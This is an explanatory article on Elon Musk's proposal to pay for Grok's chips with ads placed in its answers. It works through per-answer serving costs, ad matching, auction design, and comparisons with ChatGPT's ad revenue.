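# Elon Musk's plan to pay for Grok's chips with advertising, and his claim that AI abundance makes saving pointless

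## Grok, its owners and what it costs to answer a question

Grok is an AI chatbot from xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023. It answers typed or spoken requests with text, pictures or short videos. xAI released the first version in November 2023 and has replaced it many times since. Musk has said that advertisements in Grok's answers could pay for the costly chips it runs on. In late October 2026, he also wrote that saving for the distant future is pointless because superintelligent AI will bring abundance. A few days later, he conceded that one of Grok's products cost too much to run for the money it brought in.

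People use Grok through its own website and apps, and inside X, the social network formerly called Twitter, where Grok can search posts as users publish them. Grok and X together had about 550 million monthly users at the end of March 2026, according to *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for the stock-market listing of SpaceX, which now owns xAI. About 117 million of them, or roughly one in five, used Grok's AI features, up from 89 million three months earlier.

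Grok Bot is a separate, paid AI agent that xAI launched in August 2026. An agent is software that works through a task in many steps without waiting for an instruction at each one, and Grok Bot does this around the clock on its own virtual computer. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Grok Bot is growing fast*, gives browsing websites, drafting emails and processing invoices as examples of such tasks. Processing a month of invoices takes a long run of computation, whereas Grok gives a single reply when someone asks how to word an invoice.

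### Who owns Grok

Grok's corporate parent has changed, but Musk has controlled it throughout. On 28 March 2025 xAI bought X, which Musk also owned. Fortune (2026) puts the price at $33 billion, all in shares.

SpaceX, Musk's rocket and satellite-internet company, then bought xAI. SpaceX's *Agreement and Plan of Merger and Reorganization* (2026) is dated 31 January 2026, and the takeover took effect on 2 February. The terms valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion, according to Reuters' *SpaceX acquires xAI in record-setting deal* (2026), and xAI's investors received 0.1433 of a SpaceX share for each xAI share. On those valuations, this gave them about a fifth of the combined company. xAI was a much weaker business than SpaceX. It had billions of dollars of debt and little revenue, much of it from Musk's other companies, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s SpaceX Merger Provides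 Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026). SpaceX went public on 12 June 2026, according to Fortune (2026).

The company's name has changed twice since the takeover. On 6 July 2026 xAI announced that it was now SpaceXAI (Gizmodo, 2026). On 4 October Musk told an X user that the business would become SpaceXSI. His announcement followed President Trump's push to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to Reuters' *Musk says he will rename SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI* (2026). Musk gave no timetable, but the company's price list for developers had the new name by 10 October, though it still directs them to the "xAI console". All three names refer to the same business.

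Grok's costs now appear in SpaceX's accounts, which report the results of Grok, X and the company's AI data centers together as one segment. SpaceX used to call this the AI segment and now calls it Super Intelligence (EconoTimes, *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex*, 2026). Because Musk controlled all the companies before they merged, SpaceX recast its earlier accounts as though it had always owned xAI and X, so the segment's results include periods before the takeover.

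The segment has mostly lost money. In 2025 it took in $3.2 billion and lost $6.4 billion from operations, which was more than the $4.4 billion SpaceX earned from Starlink, its satellite-internet business. For the third quarter of 2026, however, Osmonbekov reports an operating profit of $431 million on revenue of $7.56 billion. Much of the growth came from renting computing capacity to other AI companies. Gerut (2026), in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*, also credits Grok itself and the purchase of Cursor, a maker of AI coding software. A profit for the segment therefore doesn't mean that Grok covers its own costs.

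SpaceX's outside shareholders share this bill but have little say over it. The prospectus put Musk's voting power after the listing at about 82%. SpaceX may grow again, since its *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the third quarter mentions evaluating a possible combination with Tesla, Musk's car company.

### Tokens, chips, training and serving

Grok runs on a large language model, a program that takes in text and continues it one token at a time. A token can be a short word, part of a longer word or a punctuation mark, and a thousand tokens of English come to roughly 750 words. AI companies measure and bill for a model's work in tokens.

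The model is a very large set of numbers called parameters. xAI expects its next models to have several trillion of them. To produce a token, a computer turns the text so far into numbers and multiplies them by some or all of the parameters. Graphics processing units (GPUs) suit this work because they do many multiplications at once. xAI's two groups of data centers in and around Memphis, Colossus and Colossus II, together had about one gigawatt of computing power when SpaceX filed its prospectus.

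xAI needs these chips for both training and serving. In training, engineers run vast amounts of text through the model and adjust the parameters until its predictions improve. xAI has to pay for this before the first customer arrives, and the sum is the same whether a thousand people use the model or a hundred million. Serving means running the finished model for its users (engineers also call it inference). Every answer takes up chip time, so serving cost climbs with use. If an answer earns less than it costs to serve, more users only deepen the loss. If it earns more, the surplus can go toward training and new data centers.

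Serving users has taken more computation since 2024, when AI companies introduced reasoning models, which produce long stretches of intermediate working before the reply the user sees. SpaceX told prospective investors that extra computation at this stage leads directly to better answers, which means that better answers also cost more.

### The price of one answer

The cost of an answer depends on how much text the model takes in and how much it puts out:

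**cost of an answer = tokens read × price per input token + tokens written × price per output token**

Output tokens cost more than input tokens because a GPU can process all the tokens of a question at once, but the model must generate its reply one token at a time.

xAI publishes prices for the Grok API, the interface through which outside developers connect their own software to the model. For Grok 4.7, SpaceXSI's *Key Information* gives $2 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens. Suppose that someone puts a question to Grok partway through a short chat. The model reads 2,000 tokens, made up of the question, the conversation so far and the operator's standing instructions, and it writes a reply of 500 tokens, or about 375 words. Reading costs 2,000 × $2 ÷ 1,000,000 = $0.004. Writing costs 500 × $6 ÷ 1,000,000 = $0.003. The answer comes to $0.007, seven-tenths of a cent,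 or $7 for a thousand such answers.

Many answers involve more work than that. xAI also bills for reasoning tokens, each web search, and the text the model reads from the results. The table adds plausible amounts of each to the same question, with reasoning tokens charged at the output price.

| Part of the answer | Amount | Price | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question, earlier chat, instructions | 2,000 tokens read | $2 per million | $0.004 |
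| Visible reply | 500 tokens written | $6 per million | $0.003 |
| Reasoning | 1,000 tokens written | $6 per million | $0.006 |
| Web search | 1 search | $5 per thousand | $0.005 |
| Text from the search | 3,000 tokens read | $2 per million | $0.006 |
| **Total** | | | **$0.024** |

The user still sees a reply of 375 words, but its price has more than tripled, to $24 per thousand answers.

Long conversations also cost more, because the software sends the whole exchange through the model again with every new question. If each round of the simple chat adds 600 tokens, the model reads 7,400 tokens nine rounds later, and the reading alone costs about 1.5 cents. Caching removes most of this increase, because xAI keeps the results of earlier computation and charges only $0.50 per million reusable tokens. If everything except a new 100-token question comes from the cache, reading costs just under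 0.4 cents again.

Other requests cost far more. xAI doubles its rates once a prompt reaches 200,000 tokens, about the length of a very long book, and processing a prompt of that length costs 80 cents before Grok writes an answer. Ten seconds of video at the highest listed quality costs $2.50, as much as 350 simple answers.

Ordinary chat, by contrast, is cheap even at Grok's scale. If all 117 million users of Grok's AI features asked one question a day, the answers would cost between $74 million and $253 million a quarter at API prices, depending on how many needed reasoning and a search. SpaceX's capital spending on AI, which covers lasting assets such as data centers and chips, was $16.4 billion in the third quarter of 2026. To match that figure, each user would have to ask about 65 questions a day that needed reasoning and a search. The comparison is loose, because chips last for years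 and nobody outside the company knows how many questions people ask. But most of the spending must be for other things, such as training, agents, video and the capacity that SpaceX rents out.

### Why the API price is only a rough guide

API prices are what xAI charges customers, not what it spends on chips, buildings, electricity and staff. In a document for selling shares, SpaceX says cost per token depends on the model, the computing hardware and the energy, and that it expects an advantage over competitors in hardware and energy. Those statements do not show what a Grok answer costs.

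The price could be above cost, to make a profit, or below it, to win customers. In a column that Ghedin (2026) published in Portuguese as *Elon Musk admite que o Grok Bot custa caro demais para operar*, the technology critic David Gerard argues that AI companies have mostly sold their services at a loss, hoping that the models would become cheaper to run. The price list doesn't show whether the price is above or below cost, but it does show that the two can move separately, since a developer who wants requests to go to the front of the queue pays double for the same tokens from the same model.

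The gap is even clearer when Grok searches X. A developer pays $5 for every thousand posts Grok fetches, so an answer that fetches ten posts costs the developer an extra five cents, twice the total in the table. xAI owns X and doesn't pay this fee.

The true cost per token also falls when xAI keeps its GPUs busy, because a GPU costs the same to buy whether or not it runs overnight. When customers are waiting to rent those machines, each hour spent on Grok also loses xAI an hour's rent. The list prices suggest that an ordinary text answer costs between a fraction of a cent and a few cents, but they can't support a more exact estimate.

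### How a chatbot can earn money

A chatbot company has several possible sources of income to set against that cost. Subscribers can pay a monthly fee for better models or more use, and the fee stays the same however many questions they ask. Developers and businesses can pay API fees, which rise with every token. Advertisers can pay to appear in or beside an answer, so people who would never subscribe still bring in money. Shops can pay a commission when a user buys something the chatbot helped them find.

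SpaceX's prospectus estimates that, excluding China and Russia, consumer AI subscriptions could be worth $760 billion worldwide, digital advertising $600 billion and AI applications in business $22.7 trillion. The $22.7 trillion figure reflects ambition more than demand, given that the whole segment took in $3.2 billion in 2025. Advertising is the smallest of the three markets by these estimates.

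## What Musk told advertisers about ads in Grok, and what came of it

On Wednesday 6 August 2025, in a live discussion with advertisers on X, Musk proposed putting advertisements in Grok's answers. He told them that the company had so far concentrated on making Grok the smartest and most accurate AI in the world, and had largely succeeded. He said it would now turn to "how do we pay for those expensive GPUs". The Financial Times first reported the remark, and several other outlets repeated its report.

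Morris (2025), in *Elon Musk, longtime defender of open-source AI, is bringing advertising*, quoted the remark in Fortune on 8 August 2025, almost fifteen months before Musk wrote that saving was pointless, though some later accounts place it in 2026. xAI didn't launch Grok Bot until a year after the discussion, so Musk was talking about the cost of the chatbot, not offering a remedy for the Grok Bot losses he complained of in 2026.

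### Advertising "the specific solution"

Under Musk's plan, marketers would pay to appear in Grok's suggestions. Someone who asks Grok for help has just described a problem, and Musk said that "advertising the specific solution would be ideal at that point." For example, Grok might suggest a particular brand of pump to a person who asks how to keep a basement dry.

He said little else about how this would work. Engadget's *X plans to show ads in Grok chatbot's answers* raised two questions he had left open: whether Grok would clearly label the advertised products, and whether the ads would compromise its answers. The second depends largely on where the ad goes. Grok can write the same reply it would have written anyway if a labeled ad sits below it, but if a company buys a place among the suggestions, the payment changes what Grok recommends.

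Musk didn't give a firm date either, and journalists reported his plans differently. Adegbola, in *X will put ads inside Grok AI answers*, wrote on the marketing site Search Engine Land that X would start inserting ads into Grok's responses. Social Media Today, a trade site, understood Musk to expect this "one day", which has so far proved more accurate. MediaPost's *X Plans Grok Response Ads, Musk Says* called the logistics vague.

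### Using Grok to sell ads elsewhere on X

Much of the session covered the ads X already sells in its feed and video viewer, and how Grok could take over selling them. According to Digiday's *Elon Musk outlines AI-led Grok future for advertising on X*, Musk wanted Grok to replace strategists, account managers and media buyers, who book advertising space. He said an advertiser should be able to "upload an ad and do nothing else," and Grok would find the right audience.

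That was the long-term goal. In the meantime, X was using Grok for narrower jobs, such as brand safety, which means keeping a company's ads away from offensive posts. X also wanted Grok to recommend products based on what users had done on the site, and to help advertisers create and adjust their campaigns.

Roman Grachev, who led X's advertising engineers, said Grok was also judging how ads looked. Each ad would receive an "aesthetic score", and a higher score would lower its price and improve its chances of a prominent spot in the feed. X had already banned hashtags in ads and restricted emojis. It also promised to favor advertisers whose websites kept people's attention after a click. Social Media Today thought it sensible to reward these websites, but was less convinced by the aesthetic score, because X had offered no evidence that better-looking ads get a better response and the score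 seemed to be based more on Musk's own preferences.

Musk also wanted people to shop without leaving X. The company planned a checkout for buying products from ads, and Musk spoke of one-click purchases through a service called X finance. He hoped to "overcome the curse of Twitter". He said its users had gone a decade without buying anything because the site never showed them ads for things they wanted. Digiday pointed out that shopping inside social networks had yet to catch on in Western markets. If it did, a checkout would suit ads in Grok too, since someone could ask about a wet basement and buy a pump in the same app.

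X also told advertisers to expect an "Explain this post" feature, which could easily be mistaken for advertising in Grok. MediaPost describes it as a way for users to learn more about a brand and its products. The feature adds Grok's text to an ad that a user has already seen, whereas Musk proposed putting ads into answers that users had asked for.

### Why X was courting advertisers

Linda Yaccarino, an advertising veteran, left her job as X's chief executive in July 2025. She had often acted as the go-between for Musk and marketers, some of whom he had publicly sworn at for pulling their spending. The August session was his first major public approach to marketers since she left.

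X needed the advertisers' money. The research firm eMarketer expected X's advertising revenue to rise 16.5% in 2025, to $2.26 billion, still far below the $4.14 billion of 2022, when Musk bought the company. The forecast was too high. According to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), an earlier version of its prospectus, advertising revenue fell by $595 million in 2024 because X lost advertisers, and rose by only $116 million in 2025. Social Media Today puts the 2025 total at $1.8 billion, which makes the increase about 7%.

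Musk originally hoped subscriptions would make X profitable. They grew faster than advertising, and X and Grok subscriptions together brought in an extra $365 million in 2025. But by the spring of 2026 fewer than 1% of X's users paid for its Premium plans, and advertising was the obvious way to earn money from the rest.

Before the session, X emailed some advertisers to argue that its ads had improved, saying that purchases resulting from web ads had risen 40% since June and that the average cost of advertising had fallen 7% in a quarter. These figures come from X, which sells the ads, and cover only a short period. Insiders told the Financial Times that, before X merged with xAI, its advertising team had struggled to show ads to the right people.

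Executives from Lowe's, Uber, SharkNinja and Kia asked questions on the call. Others stayed away. A week later, Digiday's *X’s automated ad vision left advertisers underwhelmed* described a lukewarm response.

### What X has announced, tested and launched

X has since built much of what Musk described to advertisers, but there is no public evidence that it has sold placement in Grok's answers.

| Feature | Furthest stage known |
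|---|---|
| Ads in Grok's answers | Announced in August 2025, with no known test or launch |
| Score for an ad's looks | In use in August 2025 |
| Ad matching with xAI's newer models | Launched in April 2026 |
| Grok as an adviser to advertisers | In testing in July 2026 |
| AI agents that manage campaigns on instruction | Launched in August 2026 |
| Grok running a whole campaign from one uploaded ad | Announced in August 2025, not available in April 2026 |
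| Buying from ads inside X | Payments service in testing since November 2025, no news of a checkout in the May 2026 prospectus |

In April, X launched a rebuilt advertising platform, which it called the biggest update to its ad system in the company's history. The platform uses xAI's models to work out users' interests and which ads to show them. Social Media Today saw it as a step toward the automation Musk had promised, but said the automation was "not happening quite yet".

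In July, X began letting some advertisers ask Grok for advice inside Ads Manager, the tool they use to run their campaigns, according to Hutchinson (2026), in *X adds Grok-powered insights to Ads Manager*. A month later, X opened its ad system to AI agents, including those of other companies, so advertisers can connect the one they prefer and use it to guide their promotions (Hutchinson, 2026, *X launches MCP server*). One option is Claude Code, an agent made by Anthropic, a competitor of xAI.

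Musk promoted the new connection himself. 24/7 Wall St.'s *X Ads goes agent-native, letting AI manage campaigns via chat* (2026) reproduces his post, "Use your AI to manage X ads!" He was referring to the software that companies use to run their ads on X. Someone who asks Grok a question would see no difference.

In the version of its prospectus published in May 2026, SpaceX said it did "not currently" sell ad placements on the Grok API. Social Media Today took the word "currently" as a sign that SpaceX might consider ads in Grok later. That may be right, but companies avoid committing themselves in legal documents, so one word is weak evidence. The statement also covers only the API, so we can't infer from it what xAI plans for the chatbot on X or in its own app.

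According to the same document, SpaceX hoped to increase advertising revenue. The company planned to get better at ads meant to produce a measurable result, such as a sale, to use AI to improve campaigns, and to introduce "richer ad formats". That last phrase could include ads in Grok's answers, but it could also refer to a new kind of video ad.

When SpaceX discussed its second-quarter results with analysts on 4 August 2026, the only reference to X's ad business was a comment by the chief financial officer, Bret Johnsen, about the rebuilt platform, according to the MediaPost article *SpaceX Earnings Reveal X's Incredible Shrinking Ad Biz* (Kirkland, 2026). On 20 August Musk posted that Grok can "earn you money", a pitch to users, who might build paid services with it. *Elon Musk says Grok can earn users money* (Mullick, 2026) lists xAI's own sources of income as consumer subscriptions, the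 API and contracts with businesses; ads in Grok are not among them.

None of these 2026 statements renews the August 2025 proposal or specifies what form ads in Grok would take, how they would be labelled or which users would see them. X may have run a small trial without announcing it, but a full launch would be hard to miss because X would have to tell advertisers what they could buy. OpenAI, by contrast, was still denying any plan for ads in ChatGPT when Musk spoke, but a year later its *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) announced the launch of ads in Britain, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea.

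### What advertising on X earns now

X's ad revenue rose from $343 million in the first quarter of 2026 to $367 million in the second, Kirkland reports. Johnsen linked the increase to the rebuilt ad platform, but advertising is usually weak in the first quarter, so some increase was likely anyway. A fairer comparison is with the second quarter of 2025, since when X's quarterly ad revenue has fallen by $83 million, or about 18%. In the second quarter of 2022, a few months before Musk took over, Twitter earned $1.08 billion from ads, almost three times as much as in the same quarter of 2026.

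Some of the remaining money has come from Musk's other companies. According to Social Media Today, Tesla bought many ads on X in 2024 but has since cut back, and other Musk businesses have also advertised there. SpaceX now owns X, so when it advertises Starlink there, the money stays within SpaceX.

SpaceX told investors that it intends to earn more advertising revenue from each user. That revenue was low in the first quarter, at about 62 cents for each of the 550 million monthly users the company reported for March.

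Advertising also makes up a shrinking share of revenue in the AI segment, which includes Grok. In the second quarter it supplied about a sixth of the segment's $2.2 billion, down from more than half in 2025.

Chips and data centers have become a much larger expense. SpaceX's capital spending on AI averaged about $179 million a day in the third quarter of 2026. X's advertising revenue from April through June would cover about two days of that spending.

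## How an advertisement gets into a chatbot's answer, and what it can earn

Musk didn't explain how an ad would get into one of Grok's answers, but OpenAI has sold ads in ChatGPT since February 2026 and has described how it chooses them. xAI would also have to work out what a user wants, find ads that fit, pick one, show it and bill the advertiser.

### Finding an ad that fits

When someone asks ChatGPT how to keep a basement dry, OpenAI uses one system to write the reply and a separate one to look for ads, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026). The ad system turns the conversation into search queries and embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists.

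The system also considers earlier messages, according to *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026). If the user's next question is only "which is the quietest?", the system can still look for basement pumps.

Advertisers have less control in ChatGPT than in ordinary search advertising, where a pump maker can bid on the words "sump pump". They can give OpenAI "context hints" about the conversations or topics that suit their product, but the hints don't guarantee a place in any particular chat. Advertisers also can't see the queries that OpenAI's system writes, and OpenAI has no plans to tell them which prompts their ads appeared with (Southern, 2026, *OpenAI Isn't Planning Prompt-Level Reports For ChatGPT Ads*).

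A common way to compare two embeddings is cosine similarity, which measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction:

**cosine similarity of a and b = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)**

Multiplying each number in one list by the number in the same position in the other, then adding the results, gives a · b. The length |a| is the square root of the sum of the squares of a's numbers. A result of 1 means the lists point the same way, and 0 means they have nothing in common.

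Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, few of which mean anything on their own. This example uses just three, which stand for removing water, repairing a house and leisure. The basement question is (3, 4, 0), an ad for a sump pump is (4, 3, 0), and an ad for a swimming-pool pump is (3, 0, 4). As a vector, each has a length of 5.

- Question and sump pump: (3×4 + 4×3 + 0×0) ÷ (5×5) = 24 ÷ 25 = 0.96
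- Question and pool pump: (3×3 + 4×0 + 0×4) ÷ (5×5) = 9 ÷ 25 = 0.36

Both ads are for pumps, but the sump pump is a much better match. Comparing a question with every ad would take too long, so OpenAI uses an index that finds close matches quickly but may occasionally miss the closest one.

A known weakness of this kind of matching is that the embedding of "I don't want a pump" may still lie close to those of pump ads, because the sentence is about pumps. *LERA* (2026), a research paper on chatbot advertising, tests for this with 100 made-up advertisers and 290 queries. Some queries reject a product outright, and others change direction partway through or only imply what the user needs.

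After the search, OpenAI also uses a language model to interpret the chat and nominate candidate ads. This should help, because a model that can follow a conversation is more likely to pick up the word "don't". Even so, the marketing-software firm SE Ranking studied more than 50,000 commercial prompts and judged about one ChatGPT ad in seven to be effectively unrelated to the prompt, Search Engine Land reports.

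Musk described something similar in August 2025, when he was talking about ads on X in general. Digiday quotes him on matching "a bunch of numbers called vectors" for content on X with "user vectors". The marketing agency WebFX says he named embeddings and cosine similarity as the method for ads in Grok, but it doesn't quote him, and neither term appears in the Digiday quotation.

A user vector would also be less useful than the user's question for choosing ads in a chatbot. The vector presumably sums up what someone has done on X over time, so a person who follows sailing accounts might get boat ads while asking about a wet basement, the problem they need to solve today. X's rebuilt ad platform finds possible ads and then ranks them, according to Social Media Today, and either approach could use that basic process.

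### The auction

OpenAI's system checks candidate ads for eligibility, relevance and likely engagement. It applies the advertisers' targeting and OpenAI's policies, and keeps campaigns within their budgets. An auction then determines which ad appears and what the advertiser pays.

Suppose that three companies want to advertise to the person with the wet basement. All pay by the click, and the auction ranks them by this score:

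**score = bid × predicted click rate**

| Bidder | Bid per click | Predicted click rate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pump maker | $5.00 | 0.5% | $0.025 |
| Waterproofing firm | $3.00 | 1% | $0.030 |
| Dehumidifier shop | $4.00 | 0.5% | $0.020 |

The score is what the platform could expect to earn from showing the ad once if the company paid its full bid. The waterproofing firm wins despite bidding the least, because users are twice as likely to click its ad.

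Under a second-price rule, the firm pays just enough to match the runner-up's score, so its price per click is $0.025 ÷ 0.01 = $2.50 instead of the full $3 it bid. This gives it a good reason to bid what a click is worth to it. A lower bid wouldn't reduce the price and might lose the auction, while a higher one might win a click for more than it's worth.

In *Ads in ChatGPT*, its guide for advertisers, OpenAI describes its method as a "relevance-weighted, second-price auction" but doesn't give the formula, so the real score may include more than a bid and a click rate.

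In the example, a thousand showings would produce about ten clicks and $25, equivalent to a CPM (price per thousand showings) of $25. If nobody clicks, OpenAI earns nothing. Advertisers can instead pay by the view and bear the risk that nobody clicks. They can also have the system look for people likely to buy, but under click billing they still pay for each click, whether or not it leads to a sale.

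OpenAI's system drops the winning ad if a final check finds it inappropriate or if it arrives too late. Otherwise, another model writes a neutral introduction, and ChatGPT shows the ad below its reply with the advertiser's name and logo, a headline, a short description, an image and a link.

In July 2026 OpenAI began testing ad placements that each show several advertisers, according to MarTech's *OpenAI tests multi-advertiser ad placements in ChatGPT*. This lets OpenAI sell more ads without adding many more placements. But when companies bid for several spots at once, it is harder to guarantee that they bid what an ad is worth to them, because a company may do better by bidding low and taking a cheaper spot further down.

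### Beside the answer or inside it

Microsoft's chatbot Copilot also puts ads below the answer and introduces them with an "ad voice" that explains how they relate to the conversation. Anthropic has said that its chatbot, Claude, will have no ads. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) lists these as the companies' official positions in May 2026.

Musk's plan was to sell places among Grok's suggestions, so the result of the auction would have to change the text of the answer.

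Researchers have proposed several ways to run such an auction. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) gives each response a number of slots where an ad could go. Advertisers bid on genres of conversation, which might include home repair, so they don't need to see anyone's chat. The platform places the ads based on the bids and its estimates of how well each ad would fit in each slot. No advertiser gets more than one slot. The number of ads is fixed in advance, so the platform has to insert that many even if none fits well.

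*Mechanism Design for Quality-Preserving LLM Advertising* (2026) describes a way to place ads without forcing them into an answer. The model writes its answer in segments, which can be tokens, sentences or paragraphs, and the platform holds a separate auction for each one. Unpaid content competes in these auctions too, so in a reply about the basement, the paragraphs on gutters and drains might have no sponsor, while a pump maker wins the paragraph on pumps.

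In *LLM-Auction* (2025), the language model receives the question and all the bids, chooses which advertisers to mention, and writes the whole response. Its training determines how much a higher bid improves an advertiser's chances of a mention. The training also penalizes the model for moving away from what the original model would have written. This penalty is based on Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. It can limit the advertisers' influence on the answer, but removing that influence entirely would also remove what they are paying for.

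Ads inside the text would also be harder to bill by the click. Someone might read Grok's suggestion and buy the pump at a local shop, and X would have no click to charge for. X could charge for each mention instead, but advertisers would have to take the value of a mention largely on trust.

### What ChatGPT's ads have earned

OpenAI shows ads to eligible adults on its free plan and on Go, a cheaper subscription. It doesn't show them to people on the Plus, Pro or business plans, or to users it identifies as under 18.

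Within six weeks of launch, OpenAI's ads in the United States were bringing in revenue at a rate of more than $100 million a year, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's US ad pilot exceeds $100 million in annualized revenue* (2026). By 31 August the rate had reached $1 billion a year, OpenAI said in *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). OpenAI got this annualized figure by scaling a recent period's revenue up to a full year.

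X's ads earned nearly $1.5 billion at an annual rate in the second quarter. ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users by August, but its ads were still earning less than X's.

OpenAI's own goals in May were much higher, at $2.5 billion of ad revenue in 2026 and $100 billion by 2030, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026). The 2026 goal looks out of reach. If ad revenue did not reach a rate of $1 billion a year until the end of August, ads had brought in less than $600 million by then. OpenAI would need more than $1.9 billion in the last four months, a rate of almost $6 billion a year.

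OpenAI has been adding advertisers fast enough to make up some of that. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* reports more than 100,000 in October, up from 20,000 in late August. But many of them are probably small businesses, and OpenAI has been cutting its prices, as The Information's *OpenAI Accelerates Ad Sprint With Meta Hires, Slashed Prices* reported that month. In November it also signed deals with two ad-technology firms to fill unsold ad space, according to The Information's *OpenAI Sign Deals With Magnite, PubMatic to Fill Unused ChatGPT Ad Space*.

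*OpenAI pitches ChatGPT ads at Cannes as CPM collapses* (Stan, 2026) reported in June that the CPM had fallen from $60 to $25 within weeks. Click prices are harder to determine. OpenAI suggests starting with a maximum bid of $3 to $5, but *6 Months Into ChatGPT Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) found advertisers paying from $3 to $22, and OpenAI had published no benchmarks that would explain the gap.

Even the lower prices seem too high. A visit from a ChatGPT ad brings a shop $0.89 in sales on average, against $2.45 for a visit from a Google search ad (Rijo, 2026, *ChatGPT ad visits earn shops $0.89 against $2.45 for Google search ads*). To match the return on Google's ads, a shop would need to pay about $0.26 for a ChatGPT click. The one account whose costs Rijo gives paid $1.72, nearly twice what the average visit brought in.

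*Google Search Ad Visits Out-Earned ChatGPT Ads In U.S.* (Southern, 2026) reports that most advertisers saw no sales at all from visits from ChatGPT ads, though a few campaigns may have been very successful. OpenAI cites an online shop that earned back three times its ad spending over 28 days, but it chose that example to attract customers, so the example is weak evidence of the typical result. A count of sales per visit would also miss anyone who saw an ad in ChatGPT and bought later by another route.

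OpenAI is trying to make its ads more useful. In September it began testing Sponsored Agents, which let users click an ad and then chat with an agent that the advertiser pays for. In October it introduced a more visual format with product pictures, which can appear while ChatGPT generates an image.

### Google and Perplexity

Google has a head start because businesses already buy its search ads and can see what they get for the money. It now also sells ads in AI Mode, its chatbot-style search. SE Ranking found ads on about 29% of commercial queries in AI Mode and 26% of commercial prompts in ChatGPT. OpenAI was showing ads almost as often as Google within months of launching them, and its larger problem is how much each visit is worth.

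Perplexity, an AI search engine, has used sponsored questions, which WebFX contrasts with the plan to put ads within Grok's responses. The advertiser pays to suggest a question that the user might want to ask next. The sponsor influences what the user asks but not the current answer, so the format falls between ChatGPT's ads and Musk's plan.

### Whether an ad pays for the answer

The revenue from an average answer depends on how often an ad appears and on its price:

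**revenue per answer = share of answers with an ad × CPM ÷ 1,000**

An answer breaks even when its advertising revenue equals the cost of serving it. At xAI's prices for developers, which are only a rough guide to its own costs, a thousand simple Grok answers cost $7, and a thousand that need reasoning and a web search cost $24.

How often ads appear is much less certain. The marketing firm Evertune ran 401,000 prompts between 21 May and 8 June and found an ad in one out of eight responses (*ChatGPT Shows an Ad in 1 in 8 Responses*). cloro's *ChatGPT Ads Penetration Study* (2026) found ads in 51% of American responses in the week to 3 July. A few weeks earlier, cloro's overall figure had dropped from about 26% to under 1%.

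The table shows the revenue from a thousand answers at several of these shares, using ChatGPT's CPM before and after its fall.

| Share of answers with an ad | Revenue at a $25 CPM | Revenue at a $60 CPM |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $0.25 | $0.60 |
| 12.5% (Evertune) | $3.13 | $7.50 |
| 26% (SE Ranking, commercial prompts) | $6.50 | $15.60 |
| 51% (cloro, United States) | $12.75 | $30.60 |

At $25, with an ad in one answer out of eight, advertising would cover a little under half the cost of a simple answer and about an eighth of the cost of one with reasoning and a search. To break even, xAI would need an ad in 28% of simple answers and 96% of the more expensive ones.

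The share of answers with an ad matters most because it varies most. The two costs differ by a factor of about 3.5 and the two CPMs by less than 2.5, but the measured shares differ by a factor of more than 50, from under 1% to 51%. The true share across all conversations is probably toward the lower end, because SE Ranking used only commercial prompts and Evertune, which sells marketing tools, tracks brands and product categories. People also ask chatbots to fix code, explain homework or talk through a bad day, and few companies want to advertise in those conversations.

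xAI couldn't simply raise the share and keep the same price, either. The best places for ads are answers to people who are about to buy something. Once those are full, any further ads go to people who are less likely to click, so the average CPM falls.

The price could also fall much further. If 1% of users click, as in the auction example, a price of $1.72 per click gives a CPM of $17.20. At $0.26 per click, the price that would match the return on Google's ads, the CPM is $2.60. Even with an ad on every answer, a thousand answers would then bring in $2.60, well below the cost of a thousand simple answers.

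OpenAI's results are a rough check on these figures. A billion dollars a year from a billion weekly users is about two cents per user per week. If each user asked ten questions a week, ads would earn $1.90 per thousand answers. The average for people who can see ads must be higher, since the billion users include subscribers on ad-free plans and people in countries where OpenAI hadn't yet introduced ads. But $1.90 is much closer to the top of the table than to the bottom.

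OpenAI's total computing bill is far larger. *ChatGPT Shows Ads*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives an estimate of more than $9 billion for 2025. Ad revenue at its August 2026 rate would cover about a ninth of that, and OpenAI's use of computing power had been roughly tripling every year. The bill also includes training and answers for paying customers, so it doesn't show whether the ads on a free answer cover its cost.

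The formula leaves out the cost of the advertising system, which must run its own models to interpret the chat and introduce the ad. It also treats good and poor answers as equally valuable to an advertiser. A more helpful answer might keep people reading and make them more likely to buy, and the added ad revenue would then cover some of the cost of the extra computation. *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026) proposes testing this by comparing the ad revenue from better and worse service when users want the same things and see the same number of ads. Without such a result, it's safer to assume that a reasoning answer costs more than three times as much and earns about the same from its ad.

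Musk wanted ads to pay for the GPUs as well as chat. If each of the 117 million users of Grok's AI features asked one question a day, and one answer in eight carried an ad at $25 per thousand views, the ads would earn about $33 million a quarter. SpaceX spent that much on AI capital projects every four and a half hours in the third quarter of 2026. An ad on every answer at $60 per thousand views would earn $632 million, still less than 4% of that quarter's AI capital spending. For ads to match that spending, each user would have to ask 26 questions a day and see an ad at the $60 rate with every answer. This calculation excludes xAI's cost of serving the answers.

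## Objections to selling space in Grok's answers

Ads in Grok would probably earn far too little to pay for xAI's chips, but they could still help X, which earns far less from advertising than Twitter did before Musk bought it. Critics doubt that the plan would bring ad revenue back to that level, and some worry more about how it would affect Grok's answers.

### Rescuing X's ad business

*X's struggling ad business can't be solved by Grok ads alone*, which the research firm EMARKETER published after Musk's pitch to advertisers, questions whether the ads would earn enough. An ad in one of every eight Grok answers might earn roughly $33 million a quarter, but even that would replace only two-fifths of the drop in X's quarterly revenue over the year to the second quarter of 2026.

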